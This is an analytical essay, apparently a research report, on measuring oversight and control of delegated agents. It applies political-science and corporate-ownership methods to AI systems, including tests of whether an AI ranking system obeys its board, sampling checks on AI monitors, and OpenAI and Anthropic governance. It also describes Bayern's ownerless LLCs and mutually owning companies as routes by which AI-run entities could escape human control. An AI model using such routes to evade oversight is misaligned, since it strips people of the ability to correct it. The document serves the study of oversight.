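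The paper derives how much freedom a principal should grant an agent when the principal can't say how often different circumstances will arise. Its best rule is partly random and lets the agent choose either a default or an option from a range that is separated from the default by a gap. A simple rule of this kind might require the ranking system to leave an application in date order or move it up by at least 50 places. A system with a mild bias towards families could not then move each family up by ten places. If it favours leaving a family in place over moving it much too far, it will move only families with a strong case.

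### Patrols, alarms and a fort in Virginia

Legislatures try to control agencies through appointments, budgets, procedures and oversight. A procedure can determine a result without anyone ordering it. In 1988, Congress wanted to close some military bases, but its members did not want to vote to close particular ones. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) describes how Congress gave the choice to an independent commission and set rules for it. Congress and the secretary of defence had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole. No more than half of the commission's staff could be people who had worked for the Defense Department, and the savings from each closure had to cover its cost within six years.

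Herbert Bateman, a congressman from Virginia who wanted to save Fort Monroe, had asked for the six-year rule. The base contained so much old refuse, including unexploded Civil War shells, that cleaning it up would have cost more than closing it would have saved in 25 years. The commission left the base open.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves through audits, inspections and regular hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, sue or demand documents, and act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the work of finding problems, while legislators get the credit for helping. Infrequent patrols therefore don't prove that legislators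 are neglecting oversight.

Patrols may also be more common than people think. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, and *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees them much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Counting only formal hearings would miss much of this oversight.

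*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who expect expert officials to mislead legislators, so that delegating power means giving it up, and others who trust oversight to prevent this. Who is right depends partly on whether people outside the agency can tell that something has gone wrong. At the housing authority, applicants may not be able to, which is a problem for alarms. Suppose the ranking system misreads a document in 10 of each week's 400 applications. Applicants who wrongly drop down the list can't see anyone else's file, and those who wrongly move up have no reason to complain, so the authority could easily go a year without a complaint. If staff reread 20 random files a week, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of that week's errors, and nearly a 90% chance of finding one within four weeks.

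### Counting discretion in the rules

Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much Congress left to the executive in 257 important laws from the decades after the Second World War. They counted the provisions that delegated a policy decision, and the kinds of constraint that came with them, such as reporting duties, time limits and rights of appeal. Their index of discretion combines the two:

Discretion = (delegating provisions / all provisions) × (1 − kinds of constraint present / all kinds of constraint)

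Suppose the housing authority's rulebook has 40 provisions, and 24 of them leave the decision to the AI system, a ratio of 0.60. Three of 12 possible kinds of constraint apply (a monthly report, a right of appeal and a deadline), a ratio of 0.25. Discretion is therefore 0.60 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45. The index would be 0 if no provision left the decision to the system, and 1 if every provision did and no constraints applied.

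Laws from the Armed Services Committee delegated the most, and tax and budget laws were among those that delegated the least. In 1973, for example, Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11%. The Clean Air Act of 1970, by contrast, required industry to use the "best available control technology" and let the Environmental Protection Agency decide what was best.

A small change to the formula can make a large difference to the result. *Delegating Regulation* (O'Halloran, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the index to 69 European Union laws on finance, but divided the total number of constraints by the number of provisions, whereas the original formula counts kinds of constraint. It also gives figures for the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, which has 686 major provisions, 322 of which delegate authority, and 341 constraints of 11 kinds. The 2018 formula gives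 a discretion score of 0.47 × 0.50 = 0.24. The 1999 book lists 14 kinds of constraint, and if Dodd-Frank has 11 of those, the original formula gives 0.47 × 0.21 = 0.10. An authority that tracks its index over time has to use the same formula throughout.

The European results show why the formula should include constraints. After 2008, EU laws delegated far more authority than before, and more of it went to the European Commission and EU agencies. Constraints also increased, so total discretion rose little. Most yearly discretion scores from 1964 to 2017 were between 0.08 and 0.22.

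*Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (2023) questions whether the constraint ratio is valid, and notes that other researchers have begun to separate constraints on a whole law from constraints on single provisions. In the invented rulebook, the right of appeal might cover all 24 of the system's decisions and the deadline only one, yet each lowers the index by the same amount. The index also gives a provision that governs the order of 400 applicants the same weight as one that governs the wording of letters. Bolton and Thrower add that Epstein and O'Halloran covered only a small subset of legislation and overlooked key aspects of it.

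*Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which deals with American local ordinances, defines a measure closer to what a tenant would care about. The score reflects how far a person's exposure to enforcement depends on an official's choice rather than the person's own conduct. It is highest where a vague law covers many people and officials can choose freely among them. A rule that let the AI system issue warnings for "unsuitable behaviour" would expose every tenant to enforcement, even though it would add only one provision to Epstein and O'Halloran's count.

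A rising index is also hard to interpret. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress grants more discretion to a president who shares its preferences. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) models a legislature that needs the executive's approval, and predicts more discretion when their preferences diverge, because the executive will more readily accept a bill that leaves it several options. The housing board might likewise leave more to the ranking system because the board trusts the system, or because the supplier refused to sign a stricter contract.

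In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler measure, the length of a statute. They argued that the longer of two laws on the same subject usually contains more detailed instructions and leaves officials less to decide. US state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, tended to be longer where the legislature faced a governor from the other party and had the resources to write detailed laws.

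Longer rules indicate more political control only as long as detail takes effort to write. The authority's drafting system can produce 50 pages as easily as five, so longer rules may mean only that the board has started using it. Kulveit and colleagues would interpret the same trend in the opposite way, as a sign that people can no longer follow the law.

### A runaway agency or an obedient one?

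Rules show what an agency may do, but neither they nor its record of sanctions shows whether it obeys. If a legislature never punishes an agency, the agency may be obeying perfectly, or the legislature may have lost control and stopped trying. The two explanations are observationally equivalent because both predict no sanctions, so more years without one wouldn't help distinguish them.

In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, had a reputation as a runaway agency. It sued oil companies and cereal makers and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the advertising rule and the most controversial investigations. Many people concluded that Congress had neglected the agency for years and was finally starting to control it.

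Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested another explanation, in which the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted until the overseers changed. As a measure of senators' wishes, they used the scores out of 100 that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobby group, gives members of Congress for their votes. These scores alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran recount that only two of the six senators on the subcommittee that oversaw the FTC in 1977 had served on it the year before. Its average score then fell much faster than the Senate's:

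| ADA score | 1977 | 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole Senate, average | 46 | 38 |
| Subcommittee, average | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee's chairman | 50 | 32 |

Weingast and Moran also compared the subcommittee's scores with the cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. When the scores were higher, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws on textile labels and price discrimination. They concluded that Congress had controlled the agency all along, through budgets, appointments and informal contact between staff, and had kept hearings in reserve as a punishment.

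The statistical evidence is weaker than this story suggests. The data end in 1976, so they leave out the change of membership that makes the story persuasive. Weingast and Moran could use their estimates to predict how the caseload would react to the new subcommittee, but not to test that prediction. Congress also passed the Truth in Lending Act only in 1968, so cases under it had to start from zero regardless of who sat on the subcommittee.

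In 1987, Terry Moe made the more general objection that the theory shows how Congress could control an agency and then assumes that it does. He also criticized the FTC studies directly, and argued that such work pays too much attention to Congress when other institutions also influence agencies. President Nixon, for example, appointed the chairmen who began to revive the FTC in 1970.

Dan Wood and Richard Waterman (1991) addressed part of this criticism. They followed the output of seven federal agencies, including inspections and enforcement actions, from the late 1970s through most of the 1980s, and checked whether it changed after political events such as a budget cut or the arrival of a new agency head. Output responded in all seven agencies, and appointments were the most important instrument. The timing makes political influence a persuasive explanation, because a slow change in public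 opinion wouldn't produce a sudden break just after a new chairman arrives. The effects of the different instruments are harder to separate, since a new president may change an agency's head and its budget within months of each other.

Agencies can also resist political control. In an earlier study of clean air enforcement, Wood found that an agency with enough resources and commitment could move its output in the opposite direction from what its political superiors wanted.

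Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin (2014) surveyed American federal executives about who influenced their agencies. They found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House over agencies that more committees oversaw. Several committees may give an agency conflicting instructions, which leaves the president to choose among them. Counting the committees would have led to the opposite conclusion. The survey has the same weakness as Hunter's interviews in Atlanta, because respondents may misjudge who has influence, but it covers agencies whose output is hard to count.

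### Changing an AI system's instructions

Wood and Waterman had to wait for an election or a new appointment, but the housing authority can change an AI system's instructions whenever it likes, including at randomly chosen times.

Suppose the board decides that more ground-floor flats should go to applicants who use wheelchairs, who currently get 30% of them. Staff rank a sample of applications by hand under the new rule and find that full compliance would raise this to 60%. The authority has four districts. It picks two at random and changes the system's instructions there in March, and changes them in the other two in June. The flats might go to wheelchair users as follows:

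| Districts | December to February | March to May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New instructions from March | 30% | 58% |
| Old instructions until June | 30% | 34% |

The share rose by 28 percentage points where the instructions changed and by 4 where they didn't, perhaps because more wheelchair users applied. The new instructions therefore account for about 24 of the 30 points the board wanted, or 80%. Four districts is a small sample, but the June change provides a second test. If the share also jumps in the other two districts in June, the instructions are very probably the cause.

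Rerunning old applications under both sets of instructions would be quicker and show how the instructions affect the ranking. The live figures also show who gets a flat after caseworkers and managers make their decisions, and whether the effect lasts. If the share falls back to 40% by October, the supplier may have updated the model, or staff may have found a way to avoid the rule.

The board's new wish has to differ from what the system would have done anyway. If the supplier had already been training the system to favour wheelchair users, the share would have risen without the board's help. It is therefore useful to reverse some changes, because a system under the board's control should move back when asked, roughly as far as it moved before.

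Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions implies that a good civil servant who hears the commissioners complain about ground-floor flats may act before any order arrives. The authority can test whether the AI system does the same by adding the minutes of such a meeting to the documents the system reads, leaving its instructions unchanged. If the ranking changes, the system is responding to what the board seems to want. This saves effort when the system guesses correctly, but it also means that anyone who can get a remark into the minutes may be able to influence who is housed.

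The system may also have several principals, as federal agencies do. An outsider can test who influences it, rather than asking it, by constructing 100 applications on which the board's rule, a manager's note and the supplier's built-in guidance each require a different decision. If the system follows the supplier in 70 cases, the board in 20 and the manager in 10, the board has much less control than its place at the top of the organisation chart suggests.

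All this is easier with software than with officials. The FTC study had to infer the agency's behaviour from yearly case counts, whereas the authority can log every ranking and repeat any of them. The authority can also replace the model overnight if it has another one ready, while no president could replace the FTC's whole staff that quickly.

The incentives apply less well to the ranking system. In Weingast and Moran's account, agencies obey because they want larger budgets and fear hostile hearings. The ranking system has no career or reputation to protect, and cutting its computing budget would leave it with less computing power but give it no reason to behave better. The board can still influence the system by complaining to the supplier, but the authority then has to check whether the supplier tries to change the model in response and whether the model changes as the supplier intended.

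Appointments have a closer equivalent in the choice of model. Since appointments mattered most in the agencies Wood and Waterman studied, an authority may get more control from choosing its model carefully than from correcting it later, although nobody has tested this.

### The legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the invented authority were in the EU, its ranking system would probably count as high-risk, because the Act covers systems that public bodies use to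 decide who is eligible for essential assistance, including help with housing.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as public benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

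The Act would lower the authority's discretion index at once, even if the caseworkers still approved whatever the system recommended. If it added two kinds of constraint, such as mandatory logs and a right for humans to stop the system, five of the 12 kinds would apply, and the index would fall from 0.45 to 0.35 (0.60 × 7/12).

In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.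 Measuring how often overseers overrule the system, and whether they catch errors planted in its advice, could show whether such guidance helps.

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do, and intervenes. Article 14 covers all three steps, but the loop also needs what Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Much of the capacity for oversight is people's time. According to Mint's figures for Anthropic, about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that an AI reviewer flags each week reach a person.

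Here one AI system patrols and raises an alarm with another layer of review. The figure of 50 fits both of the explanations that the FTC's critics and defenders argued over. The filter may be correctly screening out harmless transcripts, or it may be screening out serious ones too. People could check by reading a random 200 of the other 99,950 transcripts each week. If they found nothing serious, the share of serious cases would probably be below 1.5%, which still allows for about 1,500 a week. After ten such weeks, or 2,000 transcripts, the limit would fall to about 150 a week.

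## Who ultimately controls a company that AI systems run?

The invented housing authority has a contract with its AI supplier, but the supplier's owners choose who runs the supplier. If the main owner is another company, one has to find out who owns that company, and so on until reaching a person. Economists have traced ownership this way for tens of thousands of companies.

### Votes without profits

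A share normally gives its owner a vote and a part of the profits. Control rights are the share of votes an owner commands in a company, and cash-flow rights are the share of its profits the owner receives. Owners can separate the two by using:

- pyramids, in which they control a company through a chain of other companies
- dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others
- cross-holdings, in which a company owns shares in its own owners

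Suppose an investor owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of the authority's supplier. She receives 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 13.3% of the supplier's profits, but her control is much greater. She can outvote everybody else at A, so she decides how A votes at B, and therefore how B votes at the supplier. The weakest-link rule measures her control by the smallest holding in the chain, which gives her 51% of the supplier's votes.

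This gap can make her interests conflict with those of the other owners. If she makes the supplier overpay a firm she wholly owns by $1 million, she gains $1 million, while her share of the supplier's profits falls by only about $133,000.

### Ten per cent or twenty?

Most large shareholders hold far less than 51%, so researchers have to decide how many votes are enough for control. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) looked for the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies. The aim was to test Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's 1932 claim that the modern corporation has so many small shareholders that its managers are in charge. Economists call such companies widely held.

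La Porta and colleagues followed each chain of owners upwards and classified the companies twice, with thresholds of 20% and 10% of the votes:

| Who controls the company | 20% threshold | 10% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (widely held) | 36% | 24% |
| A family or individual | 30% | 35% |
| A state | 18% | 20% |
| Others, such as a bank | 15% | 21% |

Among medium-sized companies, 24% were widely held under the 20% threshold and 11% under the lower one. Berle and Means's description fitted Britain much better than most other countries. All 20 of the largest British companies were widely held under the 20% threshold.

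The Canadian mining company Barrick Gold shows how a threshold can mislead. Its founder and chief executive, Peter Munk, owned only 7.3% of the capital of a holding company but had 79.7% of its votes, and that company owned 16.3% of Barrick. Under the 20% threshold nobody controlled Barrick, although La Porta and colleagues thought Munk clearly did. Under the 10% threshold he controlled it, while being entitled to about 1.2% of the profits (0.073 × 0.163).

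Dual-class shares also meant that 4.46% of the capital was enough to buy 20% of the votes at the Swedish company ABB. This was unusual, as it took 18.6% of the capital on average. Pyramids were a more important way of separating votes from profits than dual-class shares, and about a quarter of the companies with a controlling owner were part of a pyramid.

A fixed threshold also ignores how much the other shareholders hold. Gerald Schwartz controlled the Canadian investment firm Onex with about 13%, because everyone else held much less. A shareholder with 28% of the Russian gas producer Novatek did not control it, because three others held 23%, 16% and 9%. Aminadav and Papaioannou (2020), in *Corporate Control around the World*, dealt with such cases by applying the Shapley–Shubik index to shareholders' votes. The index is also used to measure power on boards and committees.

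In their 2019 discussion paper, Aminadav and Papaioannou compared the two methods for 26,843 listed companies in 85 countries. In 2012, 46.3% of the companies had a controlling shareholder by the 20% rule and 51.1% by the index. The methods agreed on 90.4% of companies. The simple rule is good enough for counting controlled companies, but it can easily misclassify a particular one. A more basic problem is that about 15% of the trails ended at a private company whose owner Aminadav and Papaioannou could not identify, even after searching company reports, regulators' records and news sites by hand.

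### The 737 holders

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston mapped all the ownership chains at once in *The network of global corporate control* (2011). They started with 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database, then added all their shareholders and every company the multinationals owned shares in. This gave a network of 600,508 companies and people with about a million ownership links.

They then estimated how much revenue each holder controlled by adding up the revenue of the companies it controlled directly or through other companies. Together, 737 holders had 80% of the control over the multinationals' revenue. A group of 147 companies, mostly financial firms that owned large parts of one another, had nearly 40%. Vitali and colleagues tried three ways of converting shares into control, including a simple proportional one, and the number of holders that together had 80% stayed between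 648 and 763. *The architecture of power*, which follows the network to 2012, reports that the network's core became more concentrated after the financial crisis.

The main criticism is that this treats holding shares for clients as control. Many of the top holders were fund managers, and the profits on their shares go to the savers who invest with them. The list also ranks the Depository Trust Company 39th. This is clearly a mistake, because the company holds shares in custody so that others can trade them electronically, and its clients keep the votes.

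Fund managers are a harder case. Mallow (2019), writing as an executive of the asset manager BlackRock, emphasises that such firms act on behalf of clients. Shenkar, Heemskerk and Fichtner (2017) argue that a manager with power over the votes is the relevant owner for questions of control. They call this "mandate ownership". Their view seems right about voting, and it makes a fund manager similar to the investor at the top of the pyramid, who has many votes but little of the profit.

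It does not show that fund managers use those votes together, or at all. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no study had shown whether the 147 companies ever acted as a bloc, and claim only that the top holders could exert considerable control. Their figures measure potential control. To estimate how much control the holders actually exert, researchers would need cases in which the holders wanted something that a company's managers didn't.

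### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading AI developers have separated control from ownership so that investors can't overrule their stated missions. OpenAI did this with a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was about 27%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*, and the Foundation's was about 26%. Applying the 20% rule to these stakes would identify Microsoft as the controller, with no controlling owner above it because Microsoft is widely held.

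Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), however, the Foundation's board alone can appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the Foundation holds a special class of stock called Class N. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the company's board. It would then have no right to the profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

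A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the chain of control ends with the Foundation's directors. But all except one of the Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Most of the people who appoint and oversee the company's board therefore also sit on it. La Porta and colleagues found a similar loop in Germany, where the insurers Allianz and Munich Re each owned 25% of the other. They classified Allianz as widely held because it partly controlled its own controlling shareholder.

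Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic created two special shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes. One carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and belongs to Founder LLC, a company in which each of the seven co-founders has one vote. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither share brings profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, although the founders also own ordinary shares that do.

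On general matters, four founders who agreed could decide everything, while an outsider who bought every ordinary share would have 49.9% of the votes and could decide nothing alone. A threshold rule would therefore count the founders as controlling the company but not the trust, even though KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

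| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest stake or block of votes | Microsoft, about 27% of the equity in October 2025 | Founder LLC, 50.1% of general votes |
| Who appoints most directors | The Foundation | The trust |
| That body's right to profits | About 26%, which it could sell | None |
| People at the end of the trail | The Foundation's directors | The trustees |

According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, though the directors they elect presumably could. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, for example by putting Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings on the board in 2025. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, welcoming the choice, so the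 appointment doesn't show who would prevail if the trust and the founders disagreed.

The only real test so far came at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI depended on people who wouldn't accept the decision. If AI systems had been doing the employees' work, the revolt would have been less of a threat and the board might have held out. Automation could make legal control rights more effective, for good or ill.

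### Does a person cast the votes?

All these methods assume that the owner they identify is a person who decides how to vote. Suppose the investor who controls the authority's supplier also owns 40 other companies, and an AI system casts all her votes. Tracing ownership still assigns her 51% of the supplier's votes. An outsider then picks 20 motions from the past year and asks her how she would have voted, without telling her how the system voted. Her answers differ from the system's votes on six motions, and the system's vote stood each time, so she prevailed on none of the six. She could take back control of her votes at any time, but she would do so only if she noticed a reason to.

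Large fund managers face this problem on a bigger scale, because they vote at thousands of company meetings a year. Many have relied on proxy advisers, firms that research the motions and recommend how to vote. In January 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using these advisers for American companies and instead use its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, to analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to its portfolio managers. People at JPMorgan still have the final say, as the housing authority's caseworkers do, and a blind test would show how often their judgment changes the vote.

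Several managers might also use the same model. Suppose three of them hold 8%, 7% and 6% of a company, and the model votes the same way for each. No manager reaches even a 10% threshold for control, but the model casts 21% of the votes, enough for control under the 20% rule. Proxy advisers created a similar problem before AI, because many funds followed the same recommendations. Giving the model opposite voting policies, as with the AI delegates of online organisations, would test whether its votes change with the managers' instructions.

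AI agents can also manage a company for its owners. In a small trial in 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a shop in its office for about a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. Anthropic could stop the trial at any time, so tracing ownership correctly identified who ultimately controlled the shop.

The answer would be less clear for a widely held company, where, if Berle and Means were right, the managers have control. If AI systems did the managing, tracing control would lead to software rather than to a person. The company would still have a human board if it were registered in Delaware, as many large American companies are, because Delaware requires directors to be natural persons. But directors who approved everything the AI systems recommended would exercise very little control.

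### Companies that nobody owns

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a company might need no people at all. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, and has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever an AI system decides.
3. The person transfers the system, and any property it needs, to the LLC.
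4. The person withdraws and leaves no members.

American LLC statutes often dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, such as 90 days. Bayern argued that some of these statutes let the operating agreement override this rule. An LLC with such an agreement would continue to own property and make contracts, and the AI system running it would effectively be able to do both.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected in 2018 that this misreads the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern and was alarmed. He argued that such companies would be most successful at crime, that governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register, and that a company could move if one state changed its law. Scherer's objection seems strong for an LLC whose founder openly left it without members. It is weaker when an owner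 remains on paper but never intervenes, because that arrangement requires no unusual reading of the law.

Bayern also suggested a way around a ban, in which two LLCs are each other's only member. The equation that Vitali and colleagues started from would have no solution for such a pair. Suppose each LLC has $10 million of revenue, and the first controls x million and the second y million. The first controls the second's $10 million plus whatever the second controls, so x = 10 + y. Likewise, y = 10 + x. Together these give x = 20 + x, which no number satisfies. Vitali and colleagues assumed that no group of companies wholly controls itself, which was reasonable for companies in 2007.

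If a pair like this replaced the investor at the top of the supplier's chain, the housing authority would pay the same bills and use the same ranking system, but no person would have the right to tell the supplier's majority owner what to do.

### What should a register record?

Some countries already keep registers of the people who own or control companies. Since 2016, British companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, can appoint a majority of the board, or has significant influence in some other way. EU rules against money laundering let a company that can't identify any such person name a senior manager instead. The United States exempted American companies from its federal register in March 2025.

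The EU's fallback works badly if AI systems do the managing, because the senior manager may only sign papers. A better register would record how control works as well as who has it:

| Entry | What the invented supplier might report |
| --- | --- |
| Votes and profits at each step of the chain | 51% of the votes and 13.3% of the profits for the investor at the top |
| Who appoints directors, and what would end that right | The investor, through A and B, until any of the three 51% holdings loses its majority |
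| Who decides how the owner votes | An AI system in her office |
| Other shareholders who use the same model to vote | Funds with 12% of the votes |
| Contested votes in a yearly blind test | She prevailed in 0 of 6 |
| Who can stop or replace the AI systems that manage the company | Two named engineers, who last tried in March |

Exact percentages would let researchers apply any threshold. The conditions matter because control can change without anyone selling a share. For instance, Anthropic's filing provides for a time when most of its founders have left and their special share no longer exists. OpenAI's Foundation would lose control of the company's board if it gave up its Class N stock.

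The blind test is the most expensive entry, so a government might require it only of owners who let software decide their votes. Companies could report falsely, so inspectors would have to check a random sample, perhaps by watching the named engineers stop the system. The registrar could refuse to register a company that can't name anyone able to stop its system.

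## Can a state still act on its own when AI systems carry out its decisions?

A company register that lists who can stop the AI supplier's systems can't show whether the city could still house anyone after a shutdown. Sociologists have asked a similar question about states whose rulers could decide almost anything but had few means of carrying out their decisions.

### Deciding and carrying out

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two senses in which people call a state powerful. Despotic power is the actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann imagines a Red Queen who can have anyone within reach beheaded on a whim. In most historical empires, people who lived far from such a ruler were fairly safe. The leaders of a modern democracy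 can't behead anyone, but they can tax wages at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

The two kinds of power can vary independently, which gives four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, as in medieval Europe | Bureaucratic, as in capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, as in ancient Rome | Authoritarian, as in the Soviet Union |

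The feudal state governed through infrastructure that independent magnates, clerics and towns provided by contract and controlled themselves. A government that rents its AI systems may likewise depend on infrastructure that others control, even if it collects taxes far better than any medieval king did.

Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, found three approaches to measurement in Mann's concept. Researchers can look at the central state's capabilities, at how far its institutions reach across the territory, or at its effects on society. Soifer treats all three as necessary, so if we could put numbers on them, we would multiply:

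Infrastructural power = capabilities × reach × effects

A state that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.08 when the scores are multiplied, although their average is 0.63. Soifer also warns against assuming that a state good at taxing people is equally good at policing them.

### Taxes, statistics and rounded ages

Many researchers measure state capacity by tax revenue as a share of GDP, because collecting tax takes information, trustworthy staff and some means of enforcement. The type of tax matters too, since a state can collect customs duties at a few ports but needs records on millions of people to tax their incomes. But among states that can tax effectively, the level is a policy choice, as Hanson and Sigman (2021) point out in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*. Denmark collects over 40% of its GDP in tax and the United States under 30%, but the American tax authorities could presumably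 collect more if Congress raised taxes.

Hanson and Sigman therefore combined 21 indicators of how well states tax, coerce and administer, covering 1960 to 2015. They treated state capacity as something nobody can observe directly that affects all the indicators at once:

indicator = c + λ × capacity + error

Here c is a constant, and λ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity. A statistical program estimates the capacity scores and the values of λ together, so the data determine how much each indicator matters, unlike in CINC, the index of national resources. Of the models tested, with one, two or three separate dimensions, only the one-dimensional model gave stable results. The number of police officers per head had almost no correlation with the score (0.03), perhaps because weak states hire more police when they are in trouble.

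One check on the capacity score used an experiment in which researchers had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see how many would be returned. Among countries with the same GDP per head, a score one point higher, on a scale from about −2.3 to 3, was associated with a return rate 21 percentage points higher.

Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, looked at how well people know their own ages. They called what they were measuring "state presence", and in a 2017 article "legibility". People need an exact age mainly when a state asks for it, for example to enrol them in school or let them vote. Where it seldom asks, many people guess, and their guesses tend to end in 0 or 5. Lee and Zhang measure this with the Myers index:

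1. Count how many people in a census report an age ending in each digit from 0 to 9.
2. Repeat the count from ten different starting ages and add up the results. This corrects for deaths, which leave fewer people aged 29 than 20.
3. Without rounding, each digit would now have about 10% of the total. Add up the differences from 10%, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the sum.

Suppose 19% of reported ages end in 0, 15% end in 5, and 8.25% end in each of the other eight digits. These shares differ from 10% by 9 points, 5 points and eight times 1.75 points, which add up to 28. The index is half that total, 14, which means at least 14% of people gave a wrong age. Switzerland scored 0.15 in its 2000 census, and Sierra Leone scored 22.1 in 2004.

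A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because errors in different groups can cancel out. In one of Lee and Zhang's examples, people in their twenties who don't know their age favour odd numbers, and people in their thirties favour even ones. The two groups would score 20.5 and 22.3 separately, but only 4.4 together.

All three measures partly reflect wealth. Rich countries have more people on formal payrolls, which makes their incomes easier to tax. Hanson and Sigman's score has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per head, so the two share about 62% of their variation. People may also learn to use numbers by trading, without help from the state, so Lee and Zhang keep only the part of the index that GDP per head doesn't explain. This correction doesn't settle what the index measures. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari note that economic historians usually read rounded ages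 as a sign of poor numeracy, while political scientists put more weight on state capacity. After the correction, Rwanda in 1991, three years before the genocide, had one of the strongest results in Lee and Zhang's data, so a strong result doesn't show that a state serves its people.

### More output, fewer people who can do the work

*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2017) defines capacity as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. This definition resembles Dahl's M, and it doesn't depend on who carries out the policies. That omission used to matter less, because a state that collected income tax had to employ people who knew how to do it, and they could also do it differently or refuse.

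AI can separate these abilities. Suppose a country replaces most of its tax officials with an AI system that finds more undeclared income. Tax revenue rises from 30% to 33% of GDP, the national statistics improve, and the census office uses linked birth records to fill in everyone's exact age. The country does better on all three measures, but perhaps nobody left in the tax office can assess a complicated return by hand, change how the system chooses whom to audit, or stop an improper audit.

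Part of this change is much older than today's AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes it using the Dutch student grant system. At first, "street-level" officials dealt with students personally and had wide discretion. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

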